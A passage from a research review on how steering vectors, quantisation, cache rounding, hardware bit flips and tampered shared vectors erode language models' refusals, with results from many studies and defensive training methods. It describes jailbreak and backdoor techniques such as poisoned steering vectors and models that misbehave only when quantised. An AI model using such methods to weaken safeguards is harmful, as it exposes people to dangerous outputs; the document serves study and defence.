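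Even 37 degrees is a large change, so the steering might simply have damaged the model. But at a strength that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by less than 1%, average compliance was still 4.6%. The judge counted nonsense as safe, so most of the answers marked as compliant should be readable. However, MMLU requires single-letter answers, so it may miss damage that appears only in longer ones.

The researchers also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, and 817 of them made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. Some of those cases could be errors by the judge. If the compliance rate is about 4.6% and 6% of the answers marked harmful are actually safe, each feature would have an average of about 0.3 false positives over 100 requests. About a quarter of the features would then have at least one, far fewer than 817 out of 1,000.

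The February version gives two counts of the features that made the model comply with at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. The 353 is almost certainly right. The first version also gave 668, but it came from an earlier test, in which average compliance was 11% and the most effective feature made the model comply with 49 requests. In the later test, the highest number for any feature was 35, so the caption seems to have kept the old count.

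Features with a recognisable meaning were not clearly more dangerous than random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues report that steering with these features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than steering with random vectors. But in another test on the same model, 387 of 1,000 random vectors overcame refusals on at least five requests, compared with 353 features. The tests may have used different layers, so the comparison is rough.

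The concept a feature represented was a poor guide to whether steering with it would weaken refusals. One of the features that weakened them most represented brand identity, which a developer might use to control writing style. A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request was also unlikely to work on another, even in the same category of harm. A developer who tests a steering vector on a handful of harmful requests could therefore easily miss the ones it would make the model answer.

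Steering with the brand-identity feature also weakened refusals on a public steering service run by the company Goodfire, at the service's default settings. In some of the published examples, the model gave a disclaimer and then the harmful content. In others, it presented the content as fiction. These examples show that the failure can occur in a real product, but not how often it occurs.

Steering vectors can also be designed to cause harm. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) found that tampering with shared vectors and example sets can do this. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* for vectors taken from models with narrow harmful training.

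### Steering towards personality traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of contrastive vectors. They made vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the models the JailbreakBench requests both as written and with two simple prompt attacks from Wei and colleagues, the ban on refusal wording and the instruction to begin by agreeing.

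Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. The paper's main example is Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers steered the model towards self-awareness, and to 80% when they combined this with a simple prompt attack.

The rise from 4% to 42% is unusually large for steering without an attack. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed this model's rate on plain requests by only 3.3 points. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later steered the same model towards the same trait at the same layer. At the highest strength used in the audit, success rose by 8.1 points on plain requests and by 39.1 points when the prompt banned refusal wording. They used a different judge, which may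 explain some of the difference from the earlier result. The danger seems to come mainly from combining steering with a prompt attack, so a test that uses only plain requests would miss most of it.

The meaning of a trait was again a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect the success rate. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the rate, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Reversing a vector had roughly the opposite effect.

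Steering could have weakened refusals by damaging the models in general. The audit reports that scores on two knowledge tests were virtually unchanged, but its data only weakly support this. Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score changed by up to 12.3 points. On the other test, each of the four Qwen models scored the same to a tenth of a point under every vector reported, which is hard to explain if steering was active during the test.

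Li and Kasneci provide better data for three traits at a moderate steering strength. Steering towards the traits lowered scores on school mathematics problems by at most 1.7 points in two Qwen models, but by 5.6 to 6.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Reversing the vectors lowered scores by up to 5.1 points in the Qwen models and by 3.3 to 4.9 points in Llama. But the Qwen models lost safety mainly when steered towards the traits, which had little effect on their mathematics scores. General damage therefore can't explain much of the Qwen models' loss of safety, though it may contribute to Llama's.

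### Steering for compliance and JSON output

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two steering vectors that a developer might use to improve a product. One was meant to reduce refusals of innocent requests, and the other to make the model answer in JSON. The attackers could only send prompts and could not control the steering.

For the compliance vector, the researchers paired 100 harmless instructions with the beginnings of compliant and refusing answers, found the direction that best separated the two, and added it at nine layers. For the JSON vector, they compared the activations on 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, and steered at one layer.

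The table shows the intended benefits and the effect on 100 harmful requests from SorryBench, a test of refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Harmful requests refused: unsteered / compliance / JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% | 85% / 79% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% | 25% / 11% / 23% |
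| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% | 85% / 53% / 70% |

Both steering vectors had their intended effects, but every model refused fewer harmful requests when steered. The measured drop depends heavily on which classifier labels the responses. Unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of the harmful requests by the labels of the small classifier used for the table, but 86% by those of a larger one. By the larger classifier's labels, compliance steering cut the refusal rate to 30%.

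Compliance steering raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on 400 HarmBench requests with no prompt attack. This is a poor trade, because the unsteered model had refused only two of 100 harmless requests and so had few unnecessary refusals to remove. The increase is less surprising given that a vector made by contrasting compliance with refusal is close to a reversed refusal direction.

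The JSON vector is a better test of whether harmless steering can weaken safety, because its examples had nothing to do with refusal. With it, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 11.5% of the same requests, up from 0%. An automatic attack that rewrites prompts using several methods of persuasion succeeded 77% of the time on unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with JSON steering, and 95% with compliance steering. Two other automatic attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests. JSON steering added two successes for one attack and three for the other, which could be due to chance.

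Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to shallow alignment, arguing that steering pushes the model away from a refusal in the first few tokens. In Llama 3 and Gemma, steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the start of the answer. The forced-letter experiments are similar, since a JSON answer opens with a bracket where an apology would normally begin. The probability measurements do not establish that the early changes caused the harmful answers.

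They also argue that steering makes harmful prompts look harmless inside the model. They projected activations from a late layer of Llama 3 onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. About 61% of the harmful prompts crossed the line under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. But in the table above, this model's refusals fell by 14 points under compliance steering and by only 2 under JSON steering. Crossing the line is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse. The researchers treat the map as illustrative.

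Changing the examples used to make the vector can remove much of the harm. Xiong and colleagues made another compliance vector for Llama 3 from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 4% of plain requests without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. The automatic persuasion attack's success rates under the same three conditions were 73%, 93% and 76%. It isn't clear how much of the original vector's benefit the new one kept, because the unsteered model refused so few harmless requests that there was little to improve.

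### Whether overlap with the refusal direction explains the harm

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in their audit to the steering vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. If a vector points partly against that direction, adding it weakens the refusal signal, whatever trait the vector was made for. To test this, they compared how fast the attack success rate rose with steering strength for each vector to that vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

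The two were closely related. When the prompt told the model to begin by agreeing, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. On plain requests, it explained 61% to 92% in all six. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

The fitted line for Qwen 2.5 14B under that attack has a slope of −181. For each unit of steering strength, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would therefore raise the success rate by about 18 points more than a vector at right angles to it. Over the full range tested, from −1.5 to 1.5, the difference would be about 54 points. The line was steeper in larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more sensitive. But vector length and choice of layer also differed between models, and the trend was much weaker on plain requests.

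Correlation alone doesn't show that overlap with the refusal direction weakens refusals, so the researchers subtracted that direction from each vector before steering. This reduced steering's effect on the success rate by about 15% to 25% in most models. The result supports the overlap account because the reduction is large relative to how little of each vector was removed. The success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so a slope as steep as −181 implies that the cosines were small, probably below about 0.2. A component with a cosine of 0.2 makes up only 4% of a vector's squared length, yet removing the overlap in Qwen 2.5 14B cut the effect by 16% to 24%.

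However, most of the effect remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction may also tend to share some other property that weakens refusals.

Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the 30 autoencoder features that broke refusal on the most requests. The average cosine was 0.027, and the seven features they list individually have cosines between −0.022 and 0.024. Random directions in Llama 3.1 8B typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so these features overlap with the refusal direction about as much as random ones do.

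Their other results also suggest that the vectors don't weaken refusal through a shared mechanism. A vector that weakened refusal in general should work on many requests, but most features that got the model to comply with one request failed on others. Still, a low cosine similarity at the layer where the vector is added doesn't rule out an effect on refusal, because later layers could turn the disturbance into a weaker refusal signal. Researchers could check this by measuring that signal at each layer during steering.

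These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Li and colleagues studied contrastive trait vectors and Korznikov and colleagues studied autoencoder features. It is unclear whether overlap with one known direction is enough to explain the harm from trait vectors, and whether anything similar happens with autoencoder features.

### Separating the safety cost from the steering effect

Li and Kasneci tried to remove the harmful part of a vector without assuming that it lay along the known refusal direction. Their August 2026 method learns a direction r̂ of length 1, removes it from the vector in the same way that Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations, and scales the result back to the original length. A training procedure adjusts r̂ to minimise

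L_safety + λ₁ (L_effect − ε) + λ₂ L_false

L_safety measures how much the steered model lowers the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of its answer to a harmful request. L_effect measures how far the edited vector's effect on the trait differs from the original vector's, with ε as the tolerance. L_false measures the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise when the vector exceeds these limits and fall when it stays within them.

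The researchers tested three traits with plain requests and six kinds of prompt attack. Three of the attacks, including gradient-optimised strings, did not appear in training. The table gives attack success rates averaged over all three traits and all seven conditions.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
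| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in Qwen 2.5 7B, 45% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The edited vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect in Qwen 2.5 14B and slightly over 100% in the others. The refusal rate on borderline harmless requests stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered model's rate.

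The learned directions for different traits were similar but not identical, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This reduced the increase in success rate from sycophancy steering from 10.6 points to 4.7. Some of the harm therefore comes from something that several trait vectors share.

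The same method worked on a vector for shorter answers, which is closer to what a product developer might use. The original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points, while the edited one lowered it by 12.3 points and kept the answers just as short. However, the original vector reduced the success of gradient-optimised strings by 20.9 points, perhaps because steering can disrupt such strings, as noise can.

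Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. The practical result is strong, but it doesn't prove that the learned direction caused the harm, because subtracting a component can also add an effect that the original vector didn't have. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for the trait and the second for refusal, so that v = (1, 0) has no effect on refusal. If the learned direction is r̂ = (0.6, −0.8), subtracting v's component along it gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48). Scaled back to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6), which pushes the model towards refusing.

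The repair may work partly by adding a push towards refusal, with the limits on L_effect and L_false keeping that push from spreading to harmless requests. The Qwen models were safer with the edited vectors than with no steering, which removing a harmful component would not explain by itself. When the researchers dropped both limits for one trait in Llama, the edited vector raised false refusals by 50 points, although the original vector had lowered them slightly. A cleaner test would be to add only the removed component to an unsteered model and check whether its refusals weaken.

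These results don't fully support either account. The known refusal direction explains only a minority of the harm, so overlap with it can't fully explain the harm even for trait vectors. But the similarity between the learned directions suggests that trait vectors do act on something connected with refusal, which a cosine with one direction would only partly capture.

If a vector weakens refusals because it points against some direction, the reversed vector should strengthen them. This was mostly true in the two Qwen models, but in Llama 3.1 8B, strong steering raised the attack success rate with both the original and the reversed vectors. Under an attack that searches for readable prompts, the rate rose 29.9 points with the original vectors and 23.6 points with the reversed ones. At a third of that strength, both changed the rate by less than one point.

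Overlap with a single direction can't easily explain why steering either way along a vector does harm, but general disturbance can. Llama also lost the most mathematical ability on average, whichever way the vectors pointed. Llama was also the model in which Korznikov and colleagues found no overlap, using vectors that are long compared with the activations. The best explanation at present is that moderate trait vectors weaken refusals mostly through directions related to refusal, while strong vectors of any kind also interfere with refusal in much the same way as noise. Li and Kasneci did not try their method on random vectors or harmful autoencoder features. Doing so would help to test this explanation.

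A developer therefore can't show that a vector is safe by checking its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. *SteeringSafety*, an evaluation of several steering methods on three small models, also found that whether safety drops severely depends on the combination of method, model and kind of safety. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

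## Where activation changes arise outside the laboratory

Goedecke points out in a blog post that people who use a hosted model through an API usually can't steer its activations. Only OpenAI, for example, could offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5.

Many people run open-weight models themselves. Companies that host models often round the numbers inside them to save memory and time, which changes the activations for every customer, even though nobody intends harm.

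### Who can change what

| Who | What they can change | Evidence that refusals weaken | In use or only in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who sends text | Only the text, which then determines the activations | Jailbreak prompts that lower the refusal signal | Jailbreak prompts are in use; direct changes are impossible |
| Customer who sends images or audio | The input vectors, within limits | Noise added to the input vectors of open-weight models | Related experiments |
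| Customer of a steering service | Activations, as far as the service allows | Published examples from Goodfire's service | Services exist; the failures come from researchers' tests |
| Anyone who runs an open-weight model | All activations and weights | Removal of the refusal direction | In use, including public copies that no longer refuse |
| Company that hosts a model | All activations and weights, number formats and the grouping of requests | Tests of rounded models | Rounding is in use; the lost refusals come from tests |

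A customer who sends text can choose only among the fixed input vectors of the model's tokens. An encoder turns an image or recording into vectors that can vary almost continuously. This gives the sender finer control, but only over the input and only within the range of vectors the encoder can produce. Dubey and colleagues jailbroke open-weight models by adding noise directly to the input vectors, which a customer cannot do.

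Some services offer steering, mostly as an experiment. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Beta Steering API offers developers a sneak peek*, Anthropic offered developers access to some of Claude's internal features as a research project, not for production use. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a tool from the company Ramp that lets users steer Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Steering is also becoming easier for companies that host models. vLLM, a popular program for running models, has no built-in steering, but IBM Research has presented a toolkit that adds it.

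The clearest documented cases are altered copies of open-weight models. *Autoresearch* (Suiche, 2026) describes copies of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The makers of these copies had removed the models' refusals, so people who download them don't need to know how refusal works. There is also a commercial market. Alias Robotics openly offers a model with its refusals steered away as part of its security services. *Steering*, the page advertising those services, gives the company's own figures, which show refusals on offensive security tasks falling from 59% to 1%.

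Someone who wants a model without refusals therefore doesn't need to rely on noise or rounding errors. Unintended changes matter more to developers and customers who expect the refusals to work.

### How rounding changes a model

*Quantisation* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software scales each group of weights and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. A simple version uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and the scale

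s = (largest absolute value in the group) / 7

For each weight w, the software stores round(w / s), then multiplies that integer by s when the model runs. The table shows a group of four weights whose largest value is 0.70, so s = 0.1.

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
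| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

If the inputs to these weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the original weights give 0.70 − 0.64 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.46, while the restored weights give 0.40. A small change to the weights has changed an activation. This error is the same every time the model receives the same input, unlike random noise, which would differ from run to run.

A single large value can make the rounding much worse. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, s would be 1, and the three smallest weights would all become zero. Common methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values, which helps limit the damage.

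### Four-bit weights and weight noise

In the May 2026 study that also tested activation noise, Liu and colleagues quantised Llama 3 8B and, in separate tests, added random noise to its weights. The table shows how the HarmBench classifier labelled the model's responses.

| Change | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
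| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Weight noise, strength 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Weight noise, strength 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% |
| Weight noise, strength 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% |

With 4-bit weights, harmful answers nearly doubled while accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. With about 300 requests, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Rounding the activations as well raised the rate of harmful answers by another 4.7 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered accuracy far more.

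With 4-bit weights, the model's safety declined more than its general ability. It lost about 7% of its ability, measured from a guessing floor of about 31% as in the noise experiments, and 12% of its safe answers. When the activations were also 4-bit, ability declined more than safety, and the model lost 32% of its ability and 17% of its safe answers.

The weakest weight noise lowered accuracy about as much as rounding the weights to 4 bits did, but all three of the study's judges found fewer harmful answers with the noise. This suggests that the amount of general damage doesn't determine how much safety a model loses. Liu and colleagues give no unit for the noise strength, so it is unclear whether the noise was larger or smaller than the rounding error.

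In the same study, Qwen2 7B lost no safety. With 4-bit weights, it gave harmful answers to 27.7% of requests, compared with 29.7% before.

### Why studies of 4-bit models disagree

A larger comparison also found mixed results. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models. With 4-bit weights, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of them. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal consider ordinary quantisation usually neutral for safety. They found a larger risk in high sampling temperatures, which made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable.

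Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much less reassuring results across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality fell by less than two points or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. But another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points in all six models.

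Quantisation also affects ability and safety differently in medical models. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy on one medical test better than any other model at 4 bits, but lost the most refusals. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that the best method at 4 bits varies, so choosing a better method does not solve the problem for every model.

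Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers the best explanation so far for these disagreements. One test wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for the model and checked whether it continued. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own answer. Three small models took both tests, with different results:

- Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content more often at 4 bits, in 24.2% of cases instead of 18.0%.
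- Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, 34.8% instead of 45.0%.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

The 4-bit Llama also seemed to refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm.

To find out whether the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern mattered, Kaya computed the error E by subtracting the original weights W from the rounded ones, then built models with weights

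W + aE

Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 reverses the sign of every error. Six other models had random errors of the same size, made by shuffling the real errors or drawing new ones. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points, for the test in which each model had shifted.

| Error in the weights | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
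|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

On average, the random errors, unlike the real one, had almost no effect, so these models do not simply become less safe under any disturbance of this size. Neither reversed result is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the result with the real error. The effect also grew roughly in proportion to a. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although a check of its general language ability would probably have found nothing wrong.

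In Llama, individual random errors shifted the refusal rate by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so the real shift of −10.3 points is only somewhat outside that range. Quantisation therefore need not be especially harmful to refusals. Each rounded copy has its own error, which may raise, lower or barely change the refusal rate. This would explain why Kadadekar measured a 23-point loss of refusals in an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B, while a separately made AWQ copy in Kaya's study was no more willing to answer jailbreak prompts. The two tests also used different requests, which may account for part of the difference.

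The size of the shifts is less certain than their direction. With human labels, Qwen's increase is 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) instead of 6.2, and Kaya was the only labeller. Whatever the exact size, a developer should compare each rounded copy with its original. Such copies are already common, since chat models on phones and laptops usually have 4-bit weights.

### Rounding the activations

Software can also round the activations without changing the weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B on 520 AdvBench requests, this raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to between 33% and 42% with 8-bit activations and between 47% and 55% with 4-bit activations, depending on the method. The 8-bit methods also raised perplexity from 8.1 to between 9.6 and 9.9, a bigger rise than 4-bit weights caused in the tests by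 Liu and colleagues. These methods may therefore have done more damage than 8-bit rounding usually does.

The same study has a clearer case of safety failing before perplexity rises. Some software saves time by rounding near-zero activations to zero. Doing this to a quarter of the activations raised attack success to 28.9%, while perplexity stayed at 8.1.

Many companies round only part of the activations, such as the *KV cache*. This cache stores two vectors for each earlier token, its key and value, which attention reads as the model writes. Storing them avoids computing them again but takes a lot of memory for long texts. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the cache in 11 models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

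With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, though its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept most of their refusals until the cache was reduced to 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM's own 8-bit cache formats. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one format and 7.1% with a more precise one, compared with 0.2% in a simulation that used evenly spaced 8-bit values. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of safety. The vLLM formats are standard settings in software that companies use, but the measurements come from tests rather than a service with customers.

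Large values cause some of the lost refusals. In the worked example, a weight of 7.0 forced the smaller weights to zero, and an unusually large entry in a key or value vector can do the same to entries that matter for refusal. Xu and colleagues prevented about 77% of the lost refusals at Mistral's most sensitive layer by giving each entry there its own scale. This helped less in models such as Llama and Qwen, where the entries that matter for refusal may be among the large ones.

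Even without rounding to fewer bits, the same model can compute slightly different activations on different runs. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together, as the most common source of these differences. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

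Batching seems to have a tiny effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that batching changed 0.51% of safety results under automatic scoring. A manual check of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so batching did not make the models less safe overall.

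### Memory faults and shared components

Hardware faults can change a model's weights after it has loaded. In a Rowhammer attack, repeated access to some rows of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and a drop in models' accuracy of up to 80%. Removing refusals while keeping the model useful is presumably harder than causing general damage, because it requires flipping particular bits. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that 25 flipped bits can be enough. Both results come from experiments and are not evidence of attacks on services in use.

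Downloaded components are another risk, because the person who installs one may not know that someone has tampered with it. Kaya cites experiments in which attackers prepared models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, so a developer who tested only the full-precision version would miss the problem.

Shared steering vectors can hide a similar change. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, researchers altered about 4% to 6% of the tokens in the example texts used to make vectors for harmless purposes, such as answering in French. The resulting vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%, while the clean versions stayed below 11% in seven of eight cases. Most of the altered vectors still worked about as well as the clean ones for their advertised purpose. Recomputing a vector from its published examples would not reveal the tampering, because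 the examples contain it. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors undid about 82% of the increase, far more than it did for most of the trait vectors that Li and Kasneci tested. This difference is to be expected, since the attackers had deliberately turned their vectors against that direction.

Few safeguards would stop such a vector from spreading. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and sources of ready-made vectors. They found no digital signatures, no monitoring of what vectors do while a model runs, and no limits on which layers an add-on could change. Their malicious add-on promoted chosen brands in shopping advice while the model still refused harmful requests, so a safety test based only on refusals would not have detected it.

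## Training models to refuse even when disturbed

Refusal training normally leaves the model's weights and activations undisturbed, so the loss doesn't measure whether a refusal would survive noise. Several groups have therefore trained models to keep refusing even when something disturbs them. Others leave the weights unchanged and correct the activations, or the vectors that represent the prompt, while the model runs.

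### Adding noise to activations during training

*Adversarial training* looks for the disturbance that does the most harm and trains the model to withstand it. Applied to activations, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; h + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, h is an activation, y is the refusal the model should give, and L is large when y is unlikely. The inner step finds the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that makes the refusal least likely. The outer step adjusts the weights to make the refusal likely despite this disturbance.

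Gu and colleagues use *layer-wise patch training*, a version that takes less compute. They add random noise of the kind used in their attacks, at layers where those attacks had succeeded, instead of searching for the worst δ. The loss is the negative log-probability of the model's original safe answer, computed with the noise in place. Training takes 20 steps, or at most 160 examples. They then average the new weights with the old ones, choosing the mixture so that accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning stays within five points of the original.

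The table shows the results for three instruction-tuned models. The success rates are averages over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

| Model | Attack success under noise | School mathematics | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

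Gu and colleagues searched again for the most vulnerable layer after training, so the improvement is not just the weakness moving to another layer. But in Llama 3.1 8B the improvement was only seven points. They kept 40% of their data for testing. If they split it by request, they tested on about 40 requests, which is too few to rule out chance as the reason for such a small change.

Their main comparison is also with the original model, not with one given the same training without noise, so some of the gain could come from the extra refusal examples. The tests use random noise like that in training, although noise aimed with a gradient had been twice as effective against Llama 3.1 8B at its weakest layer.

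Circuit Breakers (2024) changes activations without adding noise. On harmful text, it trains the model to move its activations away from the original ones by minimizing max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)). On harmless text, it keeps them close to the originals by minimizing the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖. This is meant to disrupt a harmful answer regardless of the prompt that led to it.

### Training on randomly changed weights

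Liu and colleagues disturb the weights instead. Suppose two models have the same loss, and changing one weight by x raises the loss by x² in the first model and 10x² in the second. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 then raise the average loss by 0.01 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The average loss over nearby weights distinguishes the stable model from the fragile one, but an ordinary gradient doesn't, because it is zero at both points.

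*Zeroth-order* optimisation lowers that average using only values of the loss. It draws a random direction v, evaluates the loss f on either side of the current weights, and estimates the gradient as

g = v · [ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / (2β)

where β sets the size of the change. If moving along v raises the loss, the update moves the weights the other way. Each estimate is noisy, so this kind of training is slow. Liu and colleagues therefore first run 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then add a short zeroth-order stage on the layers whose disturbance weakens safety most.

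They prove that one small zeroth-order step makes the expected loss less sensitive to random weight changes if the ordinary gradient is exactly zero before the step. A hundred training steps are unlikely to bring the gradient to exactly zero, so the measurements matter more than the theorem. The table reports the answers from Llama 3 8B that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful.

| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order stage |
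|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, strength 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, strength 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, strength 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training lowered the rate by an average of 7.4 points across the five disturbances, and the zeroth-order stage lowered it by another 1.3. With about 300 requests, none of the gains from the zeroth-order stage is clearly more than chance, although the rate never rose under a disturbance. Ten zeroth-order steps also gave lower average rates than ten more steps of ordinary training under every disturbance, which is some evidence that the method itself helps.

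The evidence for refining only particular layers is weaker. Refining all of them gave a lower rate with 4-bit weights (6.7%) and a slightly higher one with activation noise of strength 0.08 (14.4%). Either way, the stage was quick and barely changed perplexity or accuracy. It took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, which had raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

### Training without the main safety neurons

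If refusal depends on a few neurons, an attacker can disable it by removing them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed *Addition by Subtraction* to spread refusal across more neurons. They find the neurons that respond most differently to matched harmful and harmless prompts, then switch them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model with the DPO loss to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. By the end, any refusals must come from other neurons. The researchers then restore the neurons they switched off.

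An ablation on Gemma 2 2B separates the effect of switching off safety neurons during training from that of the DPO training itself. The researchers attacked the model with TwinBreak, which finds and prunes safety neurons, and scored its answers from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific, convincing help). The model scored 0.71 without DPO training and 0.52 with it. Switching off random neurons during DPO training lowered the score to 0.50, while switching off the safety neurons lowered it to 0.23. Most of the protection against pruning therefore comes from switching off the safety neurons specifically.

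### Refusing after a harmful opening

Since safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues proposed training examples that begin badly and recover. Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss is

−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer)

and k varies between examples, so the model learns to refuse from many positions in an answer.

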